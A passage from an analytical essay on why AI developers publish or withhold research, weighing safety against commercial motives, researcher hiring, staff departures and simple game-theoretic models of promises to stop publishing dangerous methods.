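Commercial interest can also change direction quickly. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* reported that Alibaba and Z.ai, two leading Chinese developers, were keeping new frontier models closed. Much of the Chinese industry had spent the previous year trying to match the impact of DeepSeek's open models. ChinaTalk attributed the change to a need for revenue, because chips are expensive and Chinese developers attract far less investment than American ones.

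Four months later, Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first model in its top tier that outsiders could download. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* recounts that other Chinese companies had taken turns leading in open models while Alibaba kept its best models to itself. Alibaba kept some protection for its own sales by limiting the downloadable version to text and requiring a separate licence for hosting services or coding assistants that earn more than $50 million a year from it. It did not disclose the training data or the methods. Neither article mentions a safety test as a reason for closing in April or for opening in August.

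### How OpenAI and Google came to publish less

GPT-2 is the clearest early case of a developer withholding something on safety grounds. When OpenAI announced the language model in February 2019, it published a paper and released a much smaller version, but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It said people might use the full model to mass-produce misleading news, spam or impersonations. In the announcement, OpenAI quoted the Charter's sentence about reduced publishing and suggested that GPT-2 might be an early instance of it. It then released larger versions in stages. By August, two researchers from Brown University had trained and released their own model of the same size, and in November OpenAI released the full GPT-2, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

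OpenAI had no AI model on sale in 2019, so it had little revenue to protect, and competition explains this decision much less well than later ones. Some critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity.

In April 2026 Altman said that the fear of releasing GPT-2's weights was, in retrospect, obviously "a misplaced worry". He added that it had led OpenAI to "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing successive systems so that society can get used to each. Altman is right that GPT-2 looks harmless now, but OpenAI could not have been sure of that in February 2019, and a nine-month delay was a fairly small sacrifice. His verdict still matters for later promises, because a company that remembers its first safety-based withholding as a false alarm may want stronger evidence before it withholds something again, especially if customers are now waiting. Iterative deployment also gives no guidance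 on when to stop publishing methods, since it is a policy about releasing models.

In March 2023, OpenAI did almost the opposite with GPT-4, immediately selling access to the model but withholding its methods. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models as reasons for omitting the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. It doesn't indicate how much each reason counted, but Sutskever told both Kahn and The Verge that competition mattered more for now.

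OpenAI also wrote in the report that it planned to share further technical details with outside parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. It didn't name these parties or say when it would share the details. The idea was still useful, because an outsider who had seen the omitted details could have judged which were dangerous and which were only commercially valuable.

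Sutskever also told The Verge that OpenAI's earlier openness had been a mistake. Mollman quotes him as saying, "Flat out, we were wrong." He expected everyone to see within a few years that open-sourcing AI was unwise. Less than two years later, Altman told Reddit users that OpenAI was "on the wrong side of history" on open source, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Altman signals shift in open-source strategy and dwindling lead*. He said that not everyone at the company agreed and that the issue wasn't a top priority. In the same session, he said he expected OpenAI's lead to shrink. A company with a smaller lead has less to protect by secrecy, so commercial interest would have pushed OpenAI towards openness, though Altman may have had other reasons too. OpenAI released two open-weight models that August.

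Google tightened its own rules on publishing research in February 2023, a month before GPT-4 appeared. Jeff Dean, its longtime head of AI, had run his department like a university, and the department had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. Now he told staff to hold off sharing their work. The Washington Post learned of this from two people who knew about the meeting, and Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World* reproduces part of the Post's story. Dean said that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers, and that Google would now share papers only after it had turned the work into products.

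The trigger in Dean's rule was therefore a product launch. A method that could help someone cause great harm would be no less dangerous after Google put it into a product, so the rule makes sense as protection against competitors but very little as protection against misuse.

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had further tightened its publication rules, including through the six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reported that researchers also needed several approvals before they could publish. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* traced the change to DeepMind's 2023 merger with Google Brain, Google's other main AI laboratory. After the merger, teams working on Gemini, Google's family of commercial models, got more resources than research teams.

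DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). It also defended the rules as a way to balance research with strategic and competitive interests. DeepMind and its critics therefore mostly agreed about the motive but disagreed about how much DeepMind still published. All the accounts of the new rules come from the one *Financial Times* story and its seven scientists, so the articles that repeat them are not independent confirmation.

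A six-month embargo makes commercial sense because half a year is a valuable lead in this industry. It helps with safety only in special cases, such as computer security, where researchers often delay publishing a flaw so that the software's maker can fix it first. Nobody can fix a general training method that way, and someone who wants to misuse it can wait six months.

### Closing for profit looks like closing for safety

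If a developer promises to withhold dangerous methods and publishes less a few years later, this is much weaker evidence that it kept its promise than it seems. Suppose an observer thinks the developer is equally likely to be faithful, and always withhold a dangerous method, or to care only about profit. If a developer that cares only about profit would withhold this kind of method 90% of the time anyway, seeing it withheld should raise the observer's confidence that the developer is faithful from 50% to only about 53% (1 ÷ 1.9). If such a developer would withhold it just 20% of the time, because publishing would bring in customers, confidence should rise to about 83% (1 ÷ 1.2). These numbers are invented too, but they show how much the strength of the evidence depends on whether publishing would have been profitable.

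Outsiders need to know why a company keeps a method secret to predict what it will do when its circumstances change. Secrecy does the same good whatever the motive, but only while the motive lasts. Alibaba went from closed to open in four months when its commercial position changed, and an American company could do the same with a dangerous method if publishing it became the better business decision.

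Timing gives some indication of a developer's motive. A developer that closes for safety should do so soon after a test has found a dangerous ability, and should open up again if later tests are reassuring. The best recent example is Meta, which had built its reputation in AI on downloadable models but withheld the weights of its new model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. It offered outside developers only a "private preview" for select partners, which Fortune (2026) considered even more proprietary than its rivals' paid models. Meta said at the time that it hoped to open-source future versions. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, later told Bloomberg that the model had "triggered some high risk areas" early in training, particularly biological risk, according to telecomlive.in's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*.

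In October Meta released the weights of a version called Muse Spark Open. Meta had given this version extra safety training and found that it met the release thresholds in Meta's own framework, according to the company's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

This looks more like a safety decision than anything Google did in 2023 or 2025, because Wang named a specific danger and Meta released the weights after trying to reduce it. However, Meta judged the tests itself, and at release it had published a model card with detailed results but not yet the full evaluation report. The six months of exclusive use were also convenient for Meta, which was putting the model into its own apps. And the thresholds governed the release of weights, so we can't infer from them whether Meta would hold back a paper.

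Which papers a company blocks is better evidence of its motives than how many it blocks. A company worried about misuse would hold back work on making pathogens or breaking into computers, even if no competitor could profit from it, and would publish a commercially valuable paper that posed no danger. A company worried about rivals would do the reverse. Outsiders usually don't know which papers a company blocked, but an auditor who could read a sample of them, with the reasons managers recorded at the time, could probably tell the two kinds of company apart fairly quickly.

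A company's own explanations also help, mainly when they are unflattering. Sutskever had an obvious reason to present GPT-4's secrecy as caution, but he said it was mostly about competition, so he is easy to believe. An explanation that mentions only safety deserves less trust, because a company would want to give it whether or not it was true. It becomes more believable if the company names the misuse it fears and its rules treat a harmless but valuable method differently from a dangerous one. Altman promised in 2026 that OpenAI would be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". If he applied that promise to decisions about publishing, outsiders could check those decisions against the reasons OpenAI gave.

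### Has the sharing of safety research grown?

In the Charter, OpenAI also expected that sharing safety research would become more important, and its alignment blog and Anthropic's publication policy suggest that both companies have tried to share such research. Even *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which left out the methods, covered the model's limitations and safety properties, and OpenAI published a separate document on the model's risks.

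Growth in withholding is harder to measure, because outsiders can count only the research that developers publish. Developers do far more safety research now than in 2018, so a company could publish more of it each year while also withholding a growing share.

DeepMind held back research that showed Google's own models performing worse than others, researchers told the *Financial Times*, according to Sherwood News. It also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which ITdaily attributes to a wish not to seem "hostile". Two companies that know each other's weaknesses may both do better by keeping quiet than by advertising them to win sales, but their customers then don't learn about either company's flaws.

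Some unflattering comparisons have little to do with safety, such as a paper showing that Gemini is worse than a rival at arithmetic. But a manager who can block a paper for making the product look bad can also block one showing that the product is easy to misuse, which is the kind of safety finding outsiders most need. Selective publication can also mislead readers more than silence does. If a developer tests its model ten times, finds serious problems in four of the tests and publishes only the other six, it gives readers a false picture of the model even though it has shared a good deal of safety research.

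Commercial interest is a poor guide to what a developer should withhold. It gives developers a reason to keep training methods secret, which a promise to close later would also require once those methods became dangerous. But it also leads them to withhold test results that the public should see, and it can lead them to release a capable model's weights if they profit when others build on it.

Broader measures show disclosure declining, with some complications. The best known is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers have compiled annually since 2023. They score each company's practices against chosen indicators of openness and let the companies clarify those practices. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), they contacted 23 companies and scored 13. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford's institute for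 human-centred AI. Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18.

Part of this fall comes from changes in how the researchers measured it. In 2025 they changed the indicators and added four companies, which all scored in the bottom half and pulled the average down. The new companies can't explain the drops at Meta and Mistral, but the new indicators might explain some of them. The index also covers much more than research papers, so a low score doesn't prove that a company has stopped publishing methods. Still, only a large change in the scoring would produce falls of 29 and 37 points at companies that had kept up their disclosure.

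Stanford CRFM found that in every area the index covers, the five developers that released weights scored better as a group than the eight that didn't, but that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all came in the bottom half. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026 without a technical report or model card.

Developers can also publish a great deal without revealing their methods. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model that it had not released, Retraction Watch reported. Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing how the model found it, and about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can verify, according to the Xena Project, a blog on computer-checked mathematics.

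Prestige used to be one of the main reasons for an AI company to publish how its systems worked, because its scientists' papers were the evidence that it was doing important research. Now it can impress customers, investors and governments with what its models discover and leave out the methods, which may make a promise to stop publishing methods easier to keep. But a model that finds new mathematics might also find something dangerous in biology or computer security, and the company would then have to withhold the finding itself, however much attention it would bring. The company also gains more prestige from its models' discoveries than its researchers do, because a paper written by a model does less for their reputations than a paper of their own would.

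## Does hiring researchers depend on letting them publish?

Researchers publish partly to show what they can do. An employer can't easily judge from an interview whether someone could invent a better training method, but it can read their papers and see which conferences accepted them. Researchers keep that credit when they change jobs. If a company forbids publication, few people outside it will know how good its researchers' work is. Bostrom thought this motive was probably strongest among the most capable young researchers, who have the most to gain from showing their abilities. A company that wants to hire them has a selfish reason to let them publish, and a company that forbids it must attract them in other ways, such as higher pay or more computing power.

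In the model of a developer's temptation to publish, recruits are part of *B*, the gain from publishing. Recruitment was also Sutskever's reason in 2016 for sharing research early on. If good researchers insist on publishing, letting them publish will still help a developer recruit, however dangerous the research becomes. But if they will accept money instead, a rich company can afford to stop publishing.

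### What scientists give up in order to publish

Comparing salaries at open and secretive employers is a poor way to measure how much scientists value publishing. The best scientists tend to get both more freedom to publish and more money, so that freedom can appear to raise pay. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) avoided this problem by comparing the job offers each person received.

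Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral job. His main sample was 66 people with 164 job offers between them. For each offer he recorded the salary, whether the employer allowed publication, how strongly it rewarded publication, and whether the biologist could continue their existing research. Among offers to the same person, the more scientific jobs paid less, and the discount for permission to publish was roughly a fifth to a quarter. The more scientific jobs did not pay less across the sample as a whole. On the within-person estimate, an employer that let a biologist publish could offer $75,000 to $80,000 where one that prohibited it had to offer $100,000.

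The discount remained when Stern left out academic jobs. However, the sample was small, and the method assumes that employers were equally serious about all their offers and that those that allowed publishing didn't differ in other ways that affect pay. In *Scientific workforce*, a set of MIT lecture slides, Williams (2015) noted that Stern had tested the first assumption and designed his survey to limit problems with the second.

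The discount also varies widely between people. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, studied over 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates about to look for work. Some would refuse to give up publishing for almost any amount of money, but more than a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up without extra pay. Candidates from top universities, and those who rated their own ability highly, wanted more money to give it up.

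*The Price of Silence*, an earlier survey of 1,400 junior life scientists by Sauermann and Roach, found that a few even seemed to see publishing as a burden. They concluded that a company can keep its research secret fairly cheaply by hiring people who don't care much about publishing, but that these people will tend to be less able. The reason for wanting to publish also matters, because someone who accepts lower pay now to build a reputation may later use it to demand a raise or leave.

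### Papers and hiring in AI

The best-known example from AI is Apple, which used to ban its AI researchers from publishing. In late 2016 Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, told Business Insider that the ban could make it harder for Apple to hire the best people (*Apple is finally going to start publishing its AI research*). A month later Ruslan Salakhutdinov, Apple's new director of AI research, showed a conference audience a slide that read "Can we publish? Yes" (domain-b, *Apple to start publishing its AI research*, 2016). He said the aim was to attract and retain talent (SiliconANGLE, *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research*, 2016).

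Fortune (2016) reported that Apple's ban on publishing had hurt its hiring. Apple clearly thought so, since it gave up some of its famous secrecy. But we can't tell from that decision how many researchers Apple had lost, or how many it gained by allowing papers.

There is broader evidence that hiring leads AI companies to publish. Using 200 million job advertisements and 1.1 million publications, Ahmed's *Scientists and Firm-level Appropriation Strategy in Artificial Intelligence Research* found that companies trying to recruit AI staff published more AI papers, mainly in the fields where they were recruiting. However, they chose papers with less commercial value. A company can therefore advertise itself to researchers with work that is of little use to its rivals. This should make a promise to stop publishing easier to keep when the dangerous methods are also the commercially valuable ones,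 because the company would not have used them to recruit anyway.

Papers also help researchers get hired. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) studied about 18,000 people who first submitted work to a leading AI conference between 2017 and 2020. It compared authors whose papers were accepted with similar authors whose papers had similar ratings but were not accepted. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six large technology companies by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. That is a big effect, given that only about 11% of computer science PhD graduates joined these companies in 2020.

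Five years after researchers moved to the companies, their output of AI papers had fallen by about 46% relative to that of researchers who took tenure-track university jobs. So the companies valued papers when choosing whom to hire, but they could hire researchers without letting them publish as much as academics do.

Companies offered much more money than universities. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States. Those who moved permanently from universities to industry wrote 65% fewer papers a year, while their earnings rose by 63% relative to similar people who changed jobs within academia. The two kinds of job differ in many other ways, so the extra pay can't all be attributed to publishing less. But the best-paid 1% in industry earned $1.94 million in 2021, compared with $392,000 for their academic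 counterparts, and a pay discount like the one Stern found would matter little at that level.

Researchers care about more than pay. Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot surveyed 254 recent AI PhDs from leading American universities for *Career Preferences of AI Talent* (2020). Between 64% and 70% rated growth opportunities, professional culture, technical challenges and control over their research as extremely important, compared with about half for salary. The survey did not list publishing as a separate factor. A company might satisfy some of these wishes even if it barred publishing, by letting researchers choose their own problems and work with excellent colleagues.

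### Did DeepMind's publication rules drive researchers away?

The most detailed recent figures on AI hiring come from Zeki Data, a British data company. It used public information compiled in August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering jobs at ten companies, leaving out managers, interns and non-technical staff. According to Nolan, in the second quarter of 2023 Google DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left, but in the third quarter of 2026 it hired about two. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, DeepMind's share of such hires fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Zeki found no major AI lab that lost share more steeply in any region.

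Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that the decline coincided with DeepMind's tighter publication rules. Zeki's researchers thought the rules might have weakened one of the lab's main attractions for research-minded staff. One researcher told the *Financial Times* that a ban on publishing was a "career killer", and ITdaily reported that some people left directly because of the rules.

But if the freedom to publish were the main thing researchers wanted, the labs that hire best should be the open ones, and they aren't:

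| Company | Arrivals per departure | Approach to publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | Publishes safety research but generally not capabilities research |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | Has disclosed little about how it trains its main models, but shares some safety research |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | Added extra review of papers in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | About 12 (mid-2023), about 2 (mid-2026) | Delays some generative AI papers by six months and blocks others |

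Of the people who left DeepMind in the year before August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Few of them can have expected to publish more about training large models in their new jobs.

Some researchers may have expected to publish more about safety. Nicholas Carlini, who studies how to attack machine-learning systems, left DeepMind for Anthropic partly because friction over publishing frustrated him, according to Willison in *Career Update*. Carlini wrote in *Career Update* that people at Anthropic seemed to share his views on publishing security research. They don't publish how they train their models, but they think safety shouldn't be a competitive advantage. A lab may therefore be able to keep its training methods secret and still attract people like Carlini, as long as it doesn't obstruct the papers they want to write.

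The ratios are also a poor measure of how many people want to leave, because they rise when a company grows faster. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 researchers and lose 100 a year. If one doubles in size, it must hire 1,100 people, or 11 per departure, while if the other grows by 10%, it must hire 200, or two per departure. Zeki estimated that research and engineering staff had grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI, against 27% at DeepMind, so growth probably explains much of the gap between their ratios. Similarly, DeepMind's share of hires in its home region could have fallen from 49% to 18.6% without any drop in its own hiring, if total hiring in the region had grown about 2.6-fold.

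The timing also fits other explanations. DeepMind's staff were already complaining in November 2023, long before the six-month embargo became public. Smith (2023), in *Why top AI talent is leaving Google's DeepMind*, counted 16 former employees who had founded companies in the previous 12 months, up from seven the year before. A former employee said the new focus on products had lowered morale among some of the more research-minded staff. One investor said recruiters were offering DeepMind researchers salaries of $700,000 or $800,000.

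By 2026, current and former staff also cited the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. Fortune (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines and that DeepMind was struggling to contain a staff revolt over its defence work. Even Jeff Dean, who in 2023 had told Google's researchers to share papers only after turning the work into products, left in August 2026 to start a company. He suggested he would have more freedom there to focus on scientific discoveries, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*.

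One of Zeki's figures does fit the publication explanation quite well. The embargo applies to generative AI, and DeepMind lost ground in language models and multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text. Specialists in these areas made up 19.2% of departures over 12 months but 15.6% of hires. DeepMind gained ground in robotics and in machine learning for science. But rivals were probably also bidding hardest for language-model experts. To separate the two causes, someone would need to compare departure rates before and after the embargo for researchers whose papers it covered and researchers whose papers it didn't, adjusting for outside offers.

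DeepMind probably lost some researchers because of the rules, but money and the turn towards products look like more important causes of the decline.

### How a research culture changes after closing

Restricting publication is hardest on people who joined when the company published freely. "Anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining an AI research lab," a former DeepMind engineer told Nolan. Meta had a similar conflict in 2025, when it required extra review before its fundamental research group, FAIR, could publish. Huang and Weinberg reported in *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir* that some FAIR members found the policy hard to accept.

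LeCun, who had warned Apple about secrecy nine years earlier, considered stepping down from his post at Meta, partly because the company had named someone else chief scientist at its superintelligence labs, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*. heise online's *FAIR* reported that Meta denied preventing researchers from publishing. In November, LeCun announced that he was leaving to start a company (Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup*, 2025).

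As researchers who care about publishing leave, the pressure to publish fades. Suppose that a lab has 1,000 researchers and 600 of them care a lot about publishing. After the lab stops publishing, 30% of those who care leave each year, along with 10% of the others, and only a fifth of their replacements care. After three years, the number who care has fallen from 600 to about 290, without the lab firing anyone or changing anyone's mind. The figures are invented, but this kind of sorting is realistic. Roach and Sauermann (2010) found in *A taste for science?* that PhD students who preferred industry already had a weaker "taste for science" than those who preferred academia, and cared more about salary.

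Fast growth quickly raises the share of researchers who knew about a company's secrecy when they joined. If a company stopped publishing a year ago and its research staff has grown by 97% since then, about half of its researchers took the job knowing about the secrecy.

A developer that has already stopped publishing should find it easier to stay closed. But most of the harm to staffing comes in the first year or two, when researchers who joined because they could publish are still there and may leave together. That gives managers a reason to delay closing until after the next important project. A developer that recruits researchers by letting them publish, while telling the public that it will stop later, also creates conflicting expectations, and its researchers can punish it for disappointing them faster than the public can.

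### What departing researchers take with them

Researchers who leave a company take much unpublished knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed and which training tricks are worth the trouble. Bostrom listed the movement of staff and interns as an important way for ideas to spread, even among companies that publish. In *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) used job records to map how AI workers moved between more than 16,000 American companies, and found that companies benefit substantially from one another's investments in AI.

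Moves at the top of the industry are especially easy to see. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that three members of the founding team at Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up run by OpenAI's former technology chief, were returning to OpenAI. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper of AlphaFold went to Anthropic. People who make such moves can honour their confidentiality agreements and still know which approaches are not worth trying again.

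When departing staff spread a withheld method, closing becomes less effective, and a promise to close can become harder to keep. In the model's base case, withholding prevents half of the harm (*m* = 0.5), and the temptation to publish is 4. If departing staff spread enough of the method to reduce *m* to 0.3, the temptation rises to 5.2, because the developer gives up the same rewards to prevent less harm.

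How much staff departures weaken secrecy depends on whom the developer wants to keep a method from. A paper reaches everyone, including people who want to build a weapon, while a researcher who changes jobs usually takes the method to one other company, which also wants to keep it secret. Departures therefore greatly weaken secrecy from rivals, but have less effect on secrecy from criminals. If the worry is a race between leading labs, secrecy from rivals matters most. And if strict publication rules push researchers to leave, the rules help spread the knowledge they are meant to contain.

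Companies try to slow this down with contracts. DeepMind has used non-compete clauses that stop some staff from joining rivals for months after they quit, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025). Some senior researchers faced a year of paid "garden leave", during which they couldn't take another job. One former employee said a year was "forever in AI". Google replied that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used non-competes selectively to protect its legitimate interests.

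British law allows noncompete clauses if they are reasonable, but California does not enforce them, and since 2023 its ban has also covered agreements made elsewhere. Some researchers in Britain considered moving there to escape them. A one-year noncompete protects a commercial lead fairly well, since much of what the researcher knows will be out of date by then. It does less to stop the spread of a method that will still be dangerous in a year. It also makes it harder to resign in protest, which matters if anyone hopes that staff will make the company keep its promises.

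### Can staff enforce a promise to close?

Many researchers want to publish, but many also want more caution. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed machine-learning researchers. According to *AI Engineers Weigh In on AI Ethics*, 68% of the respondents wanted the field to give safety a higher priority, and they valued openness about research only "to a point".

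In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

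The letter and the reported fears weren't about whether to publish methods, but they show that some staff will press for restraint even when it could cost their employer money. Unlike outsiders, staff know which papers managers blocked or approved, and often why. If a developer broke its promise by quietly deciding that a dangerous method was harmless, its researchers would probably be the first to notice.

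It is less clear what they could safely do about it. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). Korbak said he was told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, but he said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

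Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the three shared and what the rules allowed. A company needs to protect some secrets, including dangerous ones, and an employee who leaks a hazardous method to expose a broken promise could do more harm than the company. But whoever is right, colleagues who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator now have a stronger reason to say nothing.

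OpenAI had fired two other researchers in 2024 for allegedly leaking information, and one of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, worked on a safety team (Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*). That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that people there who tried to publish research on AGI risks faced a "chilling effect". He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

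Kokotajlo complained that a company published too little about risks. Researchers have good reason to fight such secrecy, since it hurts both their careers and the public. If a company has promised to stop publishing, they would have to object when it publishes too much, and the people best placed to object may have written the paper themselves. Staff are therefore likely to be better at defending the publication of safety research than at keeping dangerous methods from being published. Safety researchers who did not write the paper might still object, but they would have to oppose colleagues as well as managers.

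Researchers have power mainly because they are hard to replace. In the model's base case, a credible threat to resign would make the developer keep its promise if it expected to lose at least 4 from the departures. Researchers' power is greatest when many of them care about the same breach and can easily find other work. Owning shares in the company weakens it, because staff with large holdings lose money if the company falls behind. It will weaken further if AI systems take over much of the research, since the developer will then need fewer people. This could happen around the time the promise to stop publishing comes due.

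## How do competitors' choices change what the promise is worth?

If a rival has already published a dangerous method, a developer prevents very little harm by keeping its own version secret. Hassabis gave a version of this argument for releasing the Chinchilla paper in 2022, when he said that DeepMind was not alone in knowing the result. Any developer that has promised to stop publishing later could use the same argument when that time comes, and sometimes the argument would be right.

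### When rivals publish the same method

In the model of a developer's temptation to publish, *m* is the share of the harm that withholding prevents. It is 0.5 in the base case, where the temptation is 4. Suppose that rivals now publish methods that are nearly as good, so that *m* falls to 0.1 while everything else stays the same. Withholding then prevents harm of 6 instead of 30. The developer counts a tenth of that as its own loss, so the temptation becomes

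*G* = 10 − 3 − (0.1 × 0.1 × 60) = 6.4

This is more than the 6 that the developer gains from being believed, so a developer that foresaw it would not make the promise. If it had already promised and arranged a penalty of 4 for a breach, it would still gain 2.4 by publishing and accepting the penalty. A commitment device that works while rivals are closed can therefore fail when they open up, even if nobody has weakened it.

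Rivals' papers would also affect the temptation to publish. It would rise because a secret that others have published is worth little, though the lower prestige of publishing second would partly offset this or even outweigh it. If *C* falls from 3 to 0 and *B* from 10 to 5, *G* is 4.4. The promise is then worth making again, but the penalty of 4 is still too small to make the developer keep it.

Breaking the promise does less damage in these conditions. With *m* at 0.1, the rest of the world suffers an extra 6 in harm, compared with 30 in the base case. It is hard to strongly condemn a company for publishing what anyone can already read, and a well-drafted promise would probably allow it. But every developer can make this argument at once. Two companies that hold the same unpublished method may each expect the other to publish it soon, and both may then release something that neither would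 have released alone.

In the opposite case, rivals are far behind and publish nothing. If *m* is 0.9, the temptation is only 1.6, and a fairly small penalty will make the developer keep its promise. Secrecy is probably worth more too, because rivals can't get the method elsewhere. If *C* is 5, the developer would withhold the method even without a promise.

### How far behind are the rivals?

On 3 December 2026, the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated this from benchmark scores and put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI had estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

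A rough calculation shows why a few months matter. Suppose that a method would do harm at a steady rate for two years, until defences catch up, and that a downloadable model would give criminals the same help as the method. If the model arrives after three months, withholding the method prevents an eighth of the harm, and the temptation is 6.25. If it arrives after six months, withholding prevents a quarter, and the temptation is 5.5. The promise is worth making only if the model takes more than four months to arrive. The two-year figure is invented, but real estimates of the delay fall on both sides of four months.

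However, Raschka estimated the gap in models, not in published methods. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max without disclosing how it had trained the model. Someone who downloads such a model can use it, and perhaps train it further, without learning how to build a better one. Raschka's estimate also leaves out the models that companies keep to themselves. Axios reported in November that OpenAI and Anthropic have internal models far more powerful than their public ones.

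If a criminal wants abilities that public models already have, withholding a paper delays them by only a few months, because open competitors are close behind. But a reckless company that wants to train a more powerful system needs the methods, and the leading closed developers now disclose little about theirs, so withholding probably still prevents a good deal. The second case is more relevant here because promises to stop publishing later mostly concern methods. Benchmark scores don't measure how much withholding those methods would prevent.

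### Promises that depend on what others do

A developer can try to deal with this by promising to withhold dangerous methods as long as its rivals do. To see when that helps, suppose two developers hold the same method. If one publishes, withholding by the other prevents only a tenth of the harm. If one withholds, withholding by the other prevents nine-tenths. The temptation to publish also depends on *a*, the weight that a developer gives to harm:

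| Weight on harm (*a*) | Temptation if the rival publishes | Temptation if the rival withholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 5.8 | −3.8 |

A developer with a weight of 0.2 would break an unconditional promise if its rival published, but it would not want to publish if its rival held back. It can therefore keep a conditional promise even if there is no penalty for breaking it. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side will cooperate if it is sure enough that the other will. With a weight of 0.1, the developer is still tempted to publish when its rival holds back, but a penalty of 4 is now more than enough to deter it.

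For the developer with a weight of 0.2, the expected temptation is 5.8 minus 9.6 times the probability that the rival will withhold. The developer therefore prefers to withhold only if it thinks this probability is above about 60%.

Getting to 60% is difficult because outsiders can't tell whether a silent rival is withholding the method, hasn't found it or is about to publish it. They can see a breach only once the method is out.

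An outsider with access to both companies could help. Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access", according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). An evaluator with such access at two developers could tell each that the other was holding back a particular kind of method. But a company that learns a method exists may look harder for it.

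Han, Lenaerts and colleagues modelled agreements of this kind in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022). In their model, developers race for a prize, and each can take safety precautions or skip them. Skipping them is faster but risks a disaster in which the developer loses its winnings. Over time, developers copy whatever behaviour has been most successful.

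Suppose careless development is twice as fast as careful development, and ignore small running costs. Two careless developers finish their races in half the time, so over any period they can win twice as much as two careful ones, provided they avoid disaster. Both would therefore do better to be careful if the chance of disaster is above 50%. But a careless developer takes the whole prize from a careful one, so carelessness spreads whenever the chance of disaster is below about 83%. Between those two figures, all developers would gain if they were all careful, but none gains by being the only careful one.

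Punishing every careless developer helps in that range, but where the chance of disaster is lower, it can hold back work whose risks were worth taking. Han and colleagues therefore also let developers choose whether to sign an agreement to take precautions, and punished only those that signed and then skipped the precautions. This produced good outcomes in all the short races they considered, whether other developers or an institution did the punishing. Without the punishment, a developer could sign, benefit from its rivals' caution and take no precautions itself.

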